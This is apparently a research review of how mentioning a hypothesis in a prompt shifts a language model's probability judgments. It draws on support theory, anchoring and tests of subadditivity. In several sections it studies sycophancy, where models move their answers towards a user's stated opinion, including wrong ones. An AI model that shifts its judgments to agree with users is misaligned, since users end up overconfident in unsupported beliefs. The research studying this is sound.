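# How mentioning a hypothesis in a prompt shifts a language model's probability judgments

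## What is being measured when a prompt names a hypothesis

People ask large language models how likely it is that a patient has a certain disease, that a bill will pass, or that a program contains a bug. The answer depends on the facts in the prompt, but it can also depend on which possibilities the prompt names. Psychologists have studied a similar dependence in human judgment since the 1970s. Here, a *mention* is any wording in a prompt that names a particular possibility, whether as a question, a suggestion, a report or a label. If the prompt's writer chose a mention without regard to the truth, for instance by rolling a die, the mention is *uninformative* and should not change the probability the model gives.

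Suppose a car will not start, and the only possible causes are a flat battery, a broken starter motor and a blocked fuel line. The driver describes the symptoms to a model and asks what is wrong. On another occasion, the driver describes the same symptoms and adds, "Could it be the battery?" If the model now gives the battery a higher probability, we would like to know how much higher, and whether the increase is a mistake, since the car has not changed, or a sensible response to a driver who may have a reason for asking. Even the size of the increase is hard to determine, partly because more than one probability can be obtained from a model.

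### Getting a probability out of a model

The simplest method is to ask the model for a probability. The number it writes is its *verbalized probability*. A researcher with access to the model's internal scores can use the *token probability* instead. A language model produces text by assigning a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), so the researcher can ask "Is it the battery?" and read the probabilities assigned to "yes" and "no". A third method is to ask the same question many times and count the answers.

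These methods can disagree badly. In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) took 160 short texts, each with exactly one of three labels, and asked the open-weight model Qwen3.8-27B whether each label applied and, separately, whether it did not. The two probabilities should sum to 1. When read from the first word of the answer, they summed to 0.74 on average, and in 196 of 480 pairs the model leaned towards "no" on both a statement and its negation. When the model wrote the numbers out, the average sum was 1.05 and the more common error was the opposite, a "yes" to both. The written numbers were also coarse, with 70% of them either 0.05 or 0.95, so a small effect of mentioning a hypothesis may vanish or show up as a sudden jump.

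Counting a model's answers can also give the wrong probability. In *Certain but not Probable?* (2025), GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-Chat simulated coin flips and dice rolls, and both produced heads on every flip and a four on every roll, so the frequency of heads was 100% instead of the expected 50%. Token probabilities also tend to be concentrated on a few answers. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) cites earlier findings that they are usually much more concentrated than real people's opinions, and it uses verbalized distributions because these had done best in a previous comparison.

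Verbalized probabilities also vary from one run to the next. In *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, Zhu and Griffiths (2024) asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two sizes of LLaMA-2, all now old models, the same questions about future events five times each. The answers varied most when their average was near 0.5 and least when it was near 0 or 1. Comparing one reply to a prompt that mentions a hypothesis with one reply to a prompt that doesn't therefore proves little, especially when the probability is near 0.5. The comparison needs repeated runs and the same method of reading the probability for both prompts.

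### The size of a shift

Let H be the possibility that the prompt names, p₀ its probability without the mention and p₁ its probability with it. The *log-odds* of a probability p is the logarithm of p/(1 − p), and the shift is the difference between two of these:

shift = log[p₁/(1 − p₁)] − log[p₀/(1 − p₀)]

Suppose the model gives the battery a 0.30 probability of being the cause without the driver's question and 0.45 with it. The odds nearly double, from 0.43 to 0.82, which is a shift of 0.65 in natural log-odds. The same shift would raise the probability of another cause from 0.02 to a little under 0.04. The two changes are equal in log-odds, although the first is fifteen percentage points and the second is less than two.

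The log-odds scale also matches the way evidence works. By Bayes' rule, an observation that is L times as likely when H is true as when H is false adds log L to the log-odds of H, whatever their starting value. A rational reader would therefore shift by 0.65 if they believed that drivers ask about the battery 1.9 times as often when it is at fault as when it is not. If the mention is uninformative, L is 1, so the shift should be 0.

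Log-odds are infinite at probabilities of 0 and 1, so researchers first clip extreme probabilities to some limit, and the limit affects the result. Li and colleagues compared Qwen with Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text. When they tightened the limits from 0.01 and 0.99 to 0.05 and 0.95, the gap between the two models' errors shrank from 1.74 to 1.24 on the log-odds scale.

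A mention can shift a model's probabilities without changing common accuracy scores. One such score is the *AUROC*, the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. If a mention adds the same amount to the log-odds of every case, every probability changes, but the order of the cases stays the same, and so does the AUROC.

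### The missing baseline

The definition calls for a probability without the mention, which is hard to measure. To find the probability a model assigns to a battery fault, someone has to ask about the battery, and the question "How likely is it that the battery is at fault?" already names it. Many comparisons of prompts "with" and "without" a hypothesis therefore compare a strong mention with a mild one. They understate the full effect of naming the hypothesis if the mild mention already produces part of that effect.

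Researchers can avoid this problem by asking an open question that names no hypothesis and counting how often the battery comes up over many runs. But a model that leans only slightly towards the battery may answer "battery" a hundred times out of a hundred, as with the coin, and adding a suggestion then cannot raise the count. Researchers also have to decide whether "corroded terminals" counts as a battery fault.

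Listing all three causes and asking the model to divide the probability among them treats the causes equally and makes the numbers sum to 1. But the list itself may change the judgment by mentioning a cause that the model would not have come up with. This format is also not interchangeable with a yes/no question. In tests by Li and colleagues, Qwen's first-token probabilities for the same label differed by 0.13 on average between the two formats. Rescaling the yes/no answers to sum to 1 still left a difference of 0.085.

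Another approach is to ask about each possibility in a separate conversation and add up the probabilities the model gives. The possibilities must form a *partition*, a list of which exactly one is true, like the three causes here. If the answers come to more than 1, the judgments are *subadditive*, and something has inflated at least one of them. We can run this test without knowing what is actually wrong with the car, because it checks only *coherence*, which is whether a set of probabilities follows the rules of probability. Answers of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05 are coherent even if the fuel line, given 0.05, is to blame. A sum of 1 does not prove that naming had no effect, since errors in different directions can cancel.

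Random assignment gives the cleanest comparison. Every run ends with the same question, a choice among all three causes, but the researcher randomly chooses which cause the driver asks about beforehand. The researcher then compares the battery's log-odds when the driver asks about the battery with its log-odds when the driver asks about another cause. Because the choice is random, the state of the car cannot explain a difference. This comparison measures the effect of asking about the battery rather than another cause, which may well be larger than the effect of asking about the battery rather than suggesting nothing. A third set of runs, in which the driver suggests no cause, lets the researcher measure the two effects separately.

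### Fault trees and support theory

In *Facts vs. Fears*, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980) describe an experiment they published in 1978. They showed college students a fault tree, a branching chart of the things that can stop a car from starting, and asked how many of every 100 such failures each branch accounts for. The full chart had six branches and a seventh category for all other problems. Some students saw a shorter chart that left out the branches for the starting system, the ignition system and mischief. The researchers warned all the students that the branches probably did not cover every possibility.

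Students with the full chart attributed 46.8% of failures to the three pruned branches and "other" together. Students with the pruned chart should therefore have put about 46.8% under "other", but they put only 14.0% there. The difference went to the causes still listed. The battery rose from 26.4% to 43.2%, a shift of 0.75 in log-odds, and the fuel system rose from 19.3% to 30.9%. Car mechanics with about 15 years of experience did little better. They put 21.5% under "other", while the answers of mechanics with the full chart implied 44.1%, though the groups had only 13 and 16 people. Both charts named the battery in the same words, so it gained because the pruned chart left other causes unnamed.

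Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, built a general account of such findings. In their theory people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, which they call hypotheses, and two descriptions of one event can get different probabilities. Each hypothesis A has a support s(A), the strength of the evidence for it as the judge sees it. The judged probability that A holds rather than B, when exactly one of them does, is

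P(A, B) = s(A) / [s(A) + s(B)]

The theory also assumes that a vague description of an event gets no more support than an explicit list of the ways it could happen, and that the list gets no more than the total its items would get if judged separately. Replacing a vague description with such a list is called *unpacking*. Koehler, Brenner and Tversky (1997), in *The Enhancement Effect in Probability Judgment*, model the lost support as a discount, in which the support for "not A" is the summed support of the alternatives it covers, multiplied by a weight w between 0 and 1.

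Suppose the battery has a support of 4, the starter motor and the fuel line have 3 each, and w is 0.5. Someone who considers all three causes and weighs each in full gives the battery 4/10 = 0.40 and the others 0.30 each. Someone who judges "the battery" against "something other than the battery" halves the support on the other side and gives the battery 4/(4 + 3) = 0.57. The same question about the starter motor or the fuel line gives 3/(3 + 3.5) = 0.46, so the three separate answers sum to 1.49. Each cause's odds have doubled, which raises its log-odds by 0.69. Whatever the supports are, a constant discount w shifts each log-odds by −log w. The probabilities of "the battery" and "not the battery" still sum to 1, since the formula divides the same total between the two sides. The theory therefore predicts sums of 1 for two possibilities and more than 1 for three or more.

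Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, tested both predictions on doctors and medical students. They gave 52 expert physicians the case of a 67-year-old man with a heart attack and asked each to judge the probability of one outcome, picked at random from four: death in hospital, death later within a year, survival for one to ten years, and survival beyond ten. The average judgments were 14%, 26%, 55% and 69%, which add up to 164%. With only two outcomes, the excess disappeared. Among 149 medical students, one half put the patient's chance of surviving the hospital stay at 78% and the other half put his chance of dying there at 21%, for a total of 99%. The inflation appeared when people judged one specific outcome against a group of unspecified ones. Asking about an outcome was not enough to inflate its probability, since both halves of the students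 should then have given estimates that were too high.

Bundling possibilities together affects diagnostic judgments as well. The same researchers asked 59 hospital doctors about a young woman with abdominal pain. The probability given to gastroenteritis was 31% when the form listed two diagnoses and "none of the above", and 16% when it listed three more diagnoses.

Costello and Watts (2012), in *Surprisingly Rational*, explain sums above 1 differently, without any effect of naming. In their model, people estimate a probability by counting remembered instances and misread each one with a small probability d. For an event with probability P, these errors move the average estimate towards one half, to P + d − 2dP. The average estimates for a partition of n possibilities therefore sum to 1 + (n − 2)d. As in support theory, the sum is 1 for two complements and more than 1 for larger partitions.

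The size of the excess can help separate the two accounts. Under pure noise, no average estimate can fall below d. The physicians' lowest average was 14%, so if one error rate applied to all of them, d was at most 0.14 and their four answers could have summed to at most 128%. They summed to 164%, with a 95% confidence interval that begins at 134%, so noise alone cannot explain the excess. Noise alone could easily explain an excess of a few points over three causes, and the same caution applies to models because their written probabilities are also noisy.

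Support theory has exceptions among people, too. The amount of discounting varies from case to case. Koehler and colleagues found that the totals grew when the evidence fitted all the possibilities well. Hadjichristidis, Sloman and Wisniewski compared judgments of general and unpacked descriptions, varied how typical the named instance was, and reported results contrary to the theory's prediction. They had hypothesized that people already interpret a category in terms of its typical members. The human pattern does not reliably predict how language models behave, since only one of the two systems that Li and colleagues tested, Jev, was subadditive.

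### Numbers as starting points

A prompt can also supply a number. In *Judgment under Uncertainty*, Tversky and Kahneman (1974) spun a wheel of fortune and asked subjects whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was above or below the number it landed on. The subjects then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25 among people who saw 10 and 45 among people who saw 65. Paying subjects for accuracy did not weaken the effect. Such a number is called an *anchor*, and the *anchoring index* measures its effect as the difference between the estimates divided by the difference between the anchors. Here the index is (45 − 25)/(65 − 10), or about 0.36. An index of 0 means the anchors had no effect, and 1 means the estimates differed by as much as the anchors did. Later experiments found anchoring in language models too.

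Tversky and Kahneman also suggested that someone estimating the probability of a statement may start from even odds. If so, a bare question about the battery could pull the estimate towards 50% without containing any number. This would raise the estimate for an unlikely cause and lower it for a likely one.

### Four routes from a mention to a probability

The question "Could it be the battery?" might raise the model's probability for the battery because it draws attention to the battery and leaves the other causes unspecified, as the pruned fault tree did. If the driver had said "I'd put it at 80%", the number could have acted as an anchor. The question may also convey evidence, since the driver has seen the car and the model has not. Or it may invite agreement. A model prone to *sycophancy*, the tendency to agree with what the user appears to believe, would favour the battery because the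 driver seems to favour it, whatever the driver's grounds.

These routes should produce different results. If the mention works by drawing attention to a hypothesis, its effect should shrink when the prompt describes the rival causes in equal detail. Anchoring should pull the estimate toward the suggested number, so a suggested 5% should lower an estimate that would otherwise have been 30%. If the model treats the mention as evidence, a mechanic's remark should count for more than a stranger's, and a remark that the model knows to be random should have no effect. Sycophancy should move the estimate toward the user's opinion, so "I doubt it's the battery" should lower the battery's probability even though it names the battery.

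Most experiments mix the routes. A prompt that says a mechanic is 80% sure the battery is at fault, and that the driver agrees, uses all four at once, so we can't tell from a shift in the answer which one caused it. The human studies separate the routes better, though not completely. The wheel of fortune supplied a number that everyone could see was arbitrary, but students given the pruned fault tree might reasonably have supposed that whoever drew it had left out only minor causes. Redelmeier and colleagues considered this objection to their own experiment. They answered that the heart attack experts knew other physicians were judging other outcomes, so the choice of question could tell them little about the patient.

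## When a mention counts as evidence, and whether models notice

A driver who asks about the fuel line may have smelled petrol. Someone who answers without seeing the car can't check this, but can consider how often drivers raise the fuel line when it is blocked and how often they raise it when it is not. In terms of odds, Bayes' rule for a mention M of the hypothesis H is

odds of H after M = odds of H before M × P(M | H) / P(M | not H)

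Suppose a blocked fuel line causes 5% of breakdowns, and drivers ask about it in 20% of those cases and in 5% of all others. Out of 2,000 breakdowns, 100 involve a blocked line, and 20 of those drivers ask. Of the other 1,900 drivers, 95 ask. So 20 of the 115 drivers who ask have a blocked line, or about 17%. The odds rise from 1:19 to 4:19 because drivers are four times as likely to ask when the fuel line is at fault.

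If the driver had picked the cause by rolling a die, the ratio of the two frequencies would be 1 and the probability should stay at 5%. The same holds for a driver who asks about the fuel line at every breakdown. The ratio is below 1 for a teacher who tests students with false leads and so names a cause more often when it is wrong. In that case, the mention should lower the cause's probability.

How much a mention counts as evidence also depends on the rest of the prompt. If the driver has already reported a smell of petrol, that report has raised the probability, and the question adds evidence only if it reflects something else the driver noticed. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes a related mistake by users. A user tells a chatbot a hypothesis, and the chatbot picks examples that fit it. A user who treats these as an independent sample will become too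 confident, even if they apply Bayes' rule perfectly, because the hypothesis determined which examples they saw.

### What an experiment has to establish

An experiment in which a mention shifts a model's probabilities therefore shows an error only if the mention is uninformative and the model could know that it is. Researchers often meet only the first condition. They choose a hypothesis at random, or choose a wrong one on purpose, and write it into the prompt as a user's opinion. The model can't tell from the prompt that this user differs from real ones, who often have some reason for what they suggest. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, similarly judge a change of answer by the support available when the model made it, rather than by whether the new answer is correct. They do so because good evidence sometimes points to a wrong answer and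 an unsupported guess is sometimes right.

How much a bare suggestion should move a model depends on how often users' suggestions turn out to be correct, which someone would have to count in real conversations. Without that count, researchers can still check whether a model's probabilities are consistent with each other. In *BASIL*, Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) asked models how likely an outcome was, and how likely a piece of evidence would be if the outcome occurred and if it did not. By Bayes' rule, these answers determine what probability the model should give once it has the evidence. The researchers then added an opinion to the prompt, attributed either to an unnamed third party or to the user. They counted it as sycophancy when a model moved further towards the opinion if it was the user's, and found this in several models. The extra movement mostly increased the error in models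 that were already overreacting to evidence.

The third party is a useful control because anyone's opinion may carry information. But the comparison assumes that the user knows no more than the third party, and a driver standing beside the car probably knows more.

### The same sentence as fact and as hearsay

Jhang (2026), in *Hearsay or Fact?*, tested whether models discount a report from an unnamed person. Jhang used 240 short scene descriptions taken from image captions. Each came with a statement about the scene and two extra sentences, one that people had written to make the statement more likely and one to make it less likely. The prompt gave the scene, introduced one of the extra sentences with either "Here is something else you learned" or "Someone said that", and asked how likely the statement was. Jhang tested 15 configurations, each a model with particular settings, including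 GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and several small open-weight models. Jhang ran most of them on 120 of the scenes.

When the prompt presented the sentence as fact, all 15 models shifted their probabilities in the expected direction, by 16.1 to 28.9 percentage points on average. Presenting it as hearsay reduced the shift in 13 models by 2.0 to 8.9 points, or between a tenth and a little over a third. There was no reliable reduction in gpt-oss-120b (0.9 points, with a 95% interval from −0.9 to 2.7) or Qwen3.5-4B (−0.6 points, from −4.8 to 3.5).

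These discounts are not obviously wrong. Suppose a model believes the report with probability q and would keep its original estimate if the report were false. Its estimate would then move q times as far for hearsay as for a fact. GPT-6.1 Sol moved 25.3 points for facts and 19.9 for hearsay, which corresponds to a q of about 0.79. A stranger describing an ordinary scene may well be right four times out of five. Jhang had no human answers to compare with, so we can't call the discount too small.

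In the seven configurations where Jhang compared the rates, models more often moved their probabilities in the wrong direction when the prompt presented a claim as hearsay instead of fact. For the small model OLMo-2, the rate rose from 16% to 22%. This is hard to explain, because doubt about a speaker should shrink a shift without reversing it. One scene showed two college football players in a game, and the extra sentence claimed that the players were all ten years old. Gemma 4 26B lowered its probability from 80% to 0% when the prompt stated this as fact, but raised it to 100% when the prompt reported that someone had said it.

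Jhang suggests that people often add "someone said" when they doubt a claim, and that models may have learned this. The report would then have a ratio below 1, and the reversal would be a reasonable reading. Noise probably also contributes. When Jhang repeated identical prompts, each of the two locally run models gave answers that differed between repeats by 8 to 10 points on average. Even if the models only discounted the report, the shift would be smaller, and variation of this size would reverse it more often.

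### Sources with a track record

Attributing a claim to "someone" gives a model very little information about how reliable the claim is. Shapira and colleagues tested a wider range of sources. They took multiple-choice questions that GPT-5.6 Terra, GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 had answered correctly, and added a claim that a particular wrong option was right. In one test, the prompt also stated how often the source had been correct before, and the models adopted the wrong answer more often as this figure rose. Claims from credible outside sources swayed the models more than claims from the user, which swayed them more than claims from a neutral third party.

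This ordering is sensible, but the amounts may still be wrong. In a further comparison, the model had first answered half the questions incorrectly, and the claim pointed to the correct answer. Opus 5 adopted the suggested answer 21% of the time when it came from the user and 27% of the time when it came from a source described as trustworthy. For Sonnet 5 the figures were 78% and 98%. Opus 5 resisted users' suggestions largely because it resisted suggestions from any source, including correct ones.

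Models also respond to how a source explains its knowledge. In *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026), an informant with a good forecasting record credited either a measuring post or a spirit. Every model gave the same record less weight on other claims about nature when the informant credited the spirit. Claude Haiku and Qwen discounted an informant who relied on intuition about as much as one who credited a spirit, so the lack of a method may matter more to these two than the spirit does. A method that others can check is a reason to expect a good record to continue.

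Other findings are less favourable. Jhang cites a large test by Ashkinaze and colleagues (2026) in which models were close to chance at telling reliable sources from unreliable ones and relied about twice as much on a source's popularity. Jhang also cites Schuster and colleagues (2026), who found that models preferred institutions to individuals and social media until the prompt repeated the less credible claim several times. Repeating a claim from the same source adds almost no evidence, so this change in preference looks like an error.

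### The same number from a random generator and a reliable source

An experiment can meet both conditions for showing an error by telling the model that a mention is random. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, did this with 50 factual questions that had numerical answers. Before answering, the model saw a number that was either 1.5 times the true value or the true value divided by 1.5. The prompt attributed the number either to an unrelated random-number generator or to a reliable reference source. Jhang computed the anchoring index on logarithms, so an index of 0.43 means that the estimate after the high number was about 42% above the estimate after the low one, when the high number was 125% above the low number.

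| Model | Index, random generator | Index, reliable source | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | −0.03 | 0.43 | 0.46 (0.29 to 0.66) |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.47 (0.34 to 0.61) |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low effort | 0.04 | 0.22 | 0.18 (0.04 to 0.31) |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, high effort | 0.03 | 0.01 | −0.03 (−0.24 to 0.12) |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.04 | −0.02 | −0.05 (−1.26 to 1.14) |
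| Qwen3-8B | 0.95 | −0.37 | −1.32 (−2.83 to 0.06) |

GPT-6.1 Sol and Sonnet 5.5 ignored the random numbers and moved their answers almost halfway toward the reliable source's numbers. Gemini at high effort ignored both, which may also be reasonable. In trial runs it seemed to know the answers to 80% of the questions, and it didn't need a source for those, especially one that is always wrong by half. The figures for gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3-8B are too noisy to show whether either model distinguishes the reliable source from the random numbers.

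The comparison between sources is descriptive, because Jhang did not include it among the study's confirmatory tests. In those tests, Jhang did examine whether the estimates of Sonnet 5.5 and gpt-oss-120b shifted toward random numbers, and found no reliable shift in either model. The gpt-oss-120b result is weak evidence of no effect, because the interval ranged from no shift to following the number almost completely.

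A second experiment in the same study is more relevant to probability judgments. Jhang described 32 everyday decisions between two options and asked how likely one option was to be better for the person involved. Some prompts labelled an option as the current arrangement or the preset default, and stated that the label had been assigned at random. Others stated that an independent adviser had reviewed the person's circumstances and recommended an option. Jhang compared the answers when the label or advice favoured one option with those when it favoured the other.

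Random labels made an average difference of less than 2 points in every configuration, and none of the planned tests found an effect. Advice made a difference of 50 to 72 points. GPT-6.1 Sol gave probabilities near 50% without any label, and advice shifted its answers roughly as much as evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3, which would move 50% to 75%. Models with near-zero average differences could still vary in how steady their answers were. For Qwen3-8B, the interval for the "current arrangement" label ran from −10 to 7 points, so the test could have missed a moderate effect.

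### What a question reveals about the asker

Most people do not explain how they came to ask a question, so the listener has to infer it. Besch and Gerstenberg (2026), in *Why Someone Asked 'Why'*, studied how people infer which alternative an asker has in mind. For example, "Why did Sally open the window?" might mean "rather than turn on the air conditioning" or "rather than let someone else do it". The researchers gave 200 people 15 short scenes. One group chose the alternative they thought the asker had in mind. Other groups judged what might happen next, which alternative was closest to the actual event, or what could have happened instead.

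People's choices of contrast correlated most strongly with judgments of what could have happened instead (0.82), and less strongly with closeness (0.62) and what people expected beforehand (0.58). Listeners seem to use the question as evidence about the asker's beliefs, combining it with the outcome to work out what the asker found surprising.

The researchers gave the same task to four models and collected 50 answers to each question. Llama-3.1-70B's most common choice matched the most common human choice in 12 of the 15 scenes, GPT-5.2's in 10, Mistral-7B's in 6 and Qwen2.5-7B's in 5. Random guessing among the three options would match in 5 scenes on average. Judgments of what else could have happened explained 37% of the variation in GPT-5.2's choices, compared with 67% in people's.

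In a stricter test on individual answers, none of the three kinds of judgment predicted any model's choices better than treating all the options as equally likely. That test may be harsh on models, because repeated answers from one model tend to cluster on a single option, and a confident prediction that turns out wrong scores worse than an even guess. The experiment also didn't measure probabilities, so it can't show how far a question shifts them. But it gives a reason to doubt that models reliably infer what an asker has in mind, which they would need to do to weigh a bare question properly.

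### Good reading or suggestibility

An assistant that ignored its users' suspicions would lose information. The results with stated accuracy and random labels fit the view that models treat mentions as evidence, and two findings from Shapira and colleagues support it further. Telling the model that only an independent grader, not the user, would see its answer barely changed how often it followed the user's claim, which counts against the idea that models agree to win the user's approval. When the researchers disabled a tiny set of weights that supports sycophancy in open-weight models, the models also accepted fewer corrections from reliable sources.

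The argument for suggestibility is that models give unsupported opinions too much weight. A model that gives its own answer a probability of 90% and the user's answer 5% should switch only if the user is more than 18 times as likely to propose that answer when it is correct as when the model's own answer is correct. Few unsupported opinions on exam questions are evidence that strong. But Shapira and colleagues counted changed answers without measuring probabilities, so some switches may have come from models that were nearly undecided.

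An experiment could separate the two explanations by stating the ratio L in the prompt. In some runs the prompt would tell the model that this driver asks about the fuel line in 20% of cases when it is blocked and in 5% when it is not. In others it would swap the two figures or make them equal. The researcher would then fit a line to the shifts in log-odds:

shift = a + b × log L

A model that treats the mention purely as evidence and weighs it correctly has a = 0 and b = 1. A suggestible model has a > 0, so its probability rises even when the mention carries no information. The swapped figures distinguish the two most clearly, because the correct probability falls from 5% to about 1.3%, while a suggestible model's probability may rise.

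However, stating the figures could turn the task into a textbook exercise. The six configurations that Jhang tested with random numbers also solved problems of this kind almost without error when the prompt set the figures out plainly and asked for a single answer. But in a small later trial that put the figures into a story, GPT-4o-mini's single answers were off by 11 points on average and Qwen3-8B's by 30. The experiment would therefore also need versions that describe the source in words, as a mechanic who has inspected the car or a passenger reading causes off a shuffled card. Jhang has already run a test of this sort with random labels, and the results suggest that a is close to zero for the GPT, Claude and Gemini models. However, the question already included both options, so no label could bring up a possibility that the model had overlooked.

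## Asking about one possibility at a time or about all of them

Researchers have asked models for the probability of each rival possibility separately, then added up the probabilities to see whether the total exceeds 1. The totals range from well below 1 to more than 9.

### Ten questions about one text

Li and colleagues ran the most detailed test, using 160 texts. Of these, 100 are pairs of sentences, a premise and a hypothesis that is definitely true given the premise ("entailment"), definitely false ("contradiction") or neither ("neutral"). The other 60 are medical research questions with passages from a study, and the answer the passages support may be yes, no or inconclusive.

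In one pair, the premise is that routine screening will require emergency doctors to feel responsible for dealing with substance abuse, and the hypothesis is that routine screening has no impact on preventing substance abuse. Of 100 human annotators, 60 chose contradiction, 37 neutral and 3 entailment. The researchers asked Jev and Qwen3.8-27B ten questions about each text. For this pair, the first three were whether the label is entailment, whether it is not entailment, and whether it is either neutral or contradiction. The other two labels got three similar questions each, and the tenth question was which label applies. Each question was sent as a separate request, which began with a paragraph defining all three labels and stating that exactly one applies.

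Coherent answers to the three questions of the form "Is it X?" must therefore average 1/3, whatever the text. Answers to "Is it not X?" and "Is it Y or Z?" must average 2/3. The averages over all the texts were:

| Question | Coherent answer | Jev | Qwen, first token | Qwen, written number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is it X? | 0.333 | 0.380 | 0.238 | 0.342 |
| Is it not X? | 0.667 | 0.674 | 0.498 | 0.713 |
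| Is it Y or Z? | 0.667 | 0.624 | 0.435 | not asked |
| Total of the three "Is it X?" answers | 1 | 1.14 | 0.71 | 1.03 |

Jev's three separate answers summed to an average of 3 × 0.380 = 1.14 per text, and the sum exceeded 1 on 159 of the 160 texts. Random variation can't explain this consistent excess, since two identical requests differed by only 0.012 on average. The rise from 0.333 to 0.380 is a shift of about 0.20 in log-odds. In support theory, a judge who discounts the other two labels by a little under a fifth would produce this shift.

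Unlike the students' pruned fault tree, Jev's prompt always listed all three labels, so missing alternatives can't explain the excess. The excess seems to come from the question's focus on one label. It was concentrated where Jev's answers were uncertain. The answers to "Is it X?" and "Is it not X?" added up to 1.13 when the first was between 0.3 and 0.7, but only 1.01 when it was below 0.1 or above 0.9.

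Qwen's token probabilities showed the opposite pattern, adding up to 0.71 on average and to less than 1 on 132 texts. A user who asked about the labels one by one would often have found that Qwen rated each of the three as more likely wrong than right.

### A pull towards one half

A total above 1 does not prove that naming inflates anything. A model that answered 0.5 to every question would give three labels a total of 1.5. Zhu and Griffiths explained the errors of the older models they tested by a milder pull of this kind. They asked these models about 24 pairs of events, such as rainy and cold weather on a random day in England, and combined the answers into expressions that should equal zero. One of them is

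P(rainy) + P(cold and not rainy) − P(rainy or cold)

The average result was close to zero when an expression added as many probabilities as it subtracted. It was positive when the expression added one more than it subtracted, and larger when the expression added two more. The bigger models deviated less, but none was fully coherent.

Zhu and Griffiths account for this pattern with the Bayesian Sampler, an existing model of human judgment. It assumes that a judge recalls or imagines N cases and combines them with a prior worth β cases in favour of the event and β against it. If the event's underlying probability is θ, the average estimate is (Nθ + β)/(N + 2β). The totals for a partition are the same as in Costello and Watts's account, with β/(N + 2β) in place of their error rate d. With ten cases and a β of 2, three equally likely labels would get 0.381 each, for a total of 1.14. This equals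 Jev's total, although the model doesn't treat the named label differently from the others.

Some of Jev's other answers don't fit this account. With the same values of N and β, the estimate for the remaining two labels should fall from 0.667 to 0.619, whether they are described as "Y or Z" or as "not X". Jev's average for "Y or Z" was close to that, at 0.624, but its average for "not X" was 0.674. The account also rules out average estimates below 0.143 or above 0.857, but some of Jev's answers were as extreme as 0.01 or 0.99. A pull towards one half may contribute to the excess, but a single pull of fixed strength can't produce all of it.

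### Spelling out the alternatives

Support theory also predicts that unpacking "not entailment" into "either neutral or contradiction" will never lower its probability. But the explicit list lowered the average probability in both systems, by 0.050 for Jev and by 0.063 for Qwen's token probabilities.

The theory's upper limit held, since the models gave a list of possibilities a lower probability than the sum of the probabilities they gave its items separately. Jev's probabilities for two single labels added up to 0.76 on average, but it gave the pair 0.62, a gap of 0.14. For Qwen, the gap was only 0.04.

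Listing the alternatives didn't raise their probability, perhaps because the opening paragraph had already named all three labels, so "not entailment" was hardly vague. That could eliminate the unpacking effect, but it would not reverse it. Part of Qwen's reversal may come from the way the researchers read its answers. On 30% of the "Y or Z" questions, "yes" and "no" together received less than 0.8 of the first-token probability, compared with 1.5% of the other yes/no questions. Qwen may have been inclined to reply with one of the two labels, as people do when someone asks "Is it tea or coffee?" This can't explain Jev's answers, because Jev returns no text. Li and colleagues used only one wording for each kind of question, and other phrasings might change the result.

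### Readout and question form

Qwen's two readouts disagree here as well. Its written total of 1.03 is close to 1 only because two opposite errors offset each other. The written probabilities add up to about 0.91 on the sentence pairs and about 1.22 on the medical questions, so whether naming a label appears to raise or lower its probability depends on which dataset is tested.

The order and coding of the answers can also produce an apparent effect of naming. Chen and Li (2026), in *Probability Contracts*, tested Jev and three smaller local configurations on 1,000 invented populations for which they could calculate the exact probabilities. The instruction-tuned version of Qwen3.5-4B gave an event and its opposite probabilities that summed to about 1.80 on average, instead of 1. Swapping both the displayed order of "no" and "yes" and the codes that stood for them reduced the average error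 in that sum from 0.80 to 0.44. The named event had not changed, so a large part of the excess depended on how the prompt presented the answers.

In one case, a population has four categories, containing 67, 85, 9 and 79 members. The prompt also gives the probability of the observed evidence in each category, which is 1/2, 9/10, 1 and 1/2 respectively. Multiplying each count by its probability gives weights of 33.5, 76.5, 9 and 39.5, totaling 158.5. Event A covers the first two categories, so its probability given the evidence is 110/158.5, or 0.694. Jev gave A a probability of 0.84 in response to a yes/no question and 0.97 when A and its opposite were two options in a choice. The overestimate was larger when the opposite was listed, even though listing it should have shifted probability away from A.

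Across all the populations, Jev's answers to the two forms differed by 0.19 on average. Suppose software acts on these answers, and a wrong decision is ten times as bad as passing the case to a person. The software should then decide for itself only when the probability is at least 0.90, and switching between the two forms would change its action in 32.8% of the cases. Agreement between the forms is only limited evidence that the answers are accurate, because the gap between them revealed just 11 to 52% of their average error, depending on the configuration.

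Li and colleagues found a smaller gap with their three labels. Jev's yes/no answer for a label differed by 0.091 on average from its answer in the three-way choice, where the probabilities had to add up to 1. Rescaling the yes/no answers to add up to 1 left a difference of 0.096, so inflation by a common factor can't explain the whole difference. Asking all ten questions in a single request, including those about the other labels, changed Jev's answers no more than repeating a request did.

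### Newer models and simple sums

Ordinary chat models used to fail even the two-way check. In *Exploring the Potential for Large Language Models to Demonstrate Rational Probabilistic Beliefs*, Freedman and Toni (2025) asked GPT-4o for the probability of each of 100 claims and of its negation, and averaged five answers to each question. The two averages should total 100%, but they were off by more than 10 points for 59 of the claims and by more than 15 points for 46. Asking the model to think step by step barely helped, lowering the first count to 56 and leaving the second at 46.

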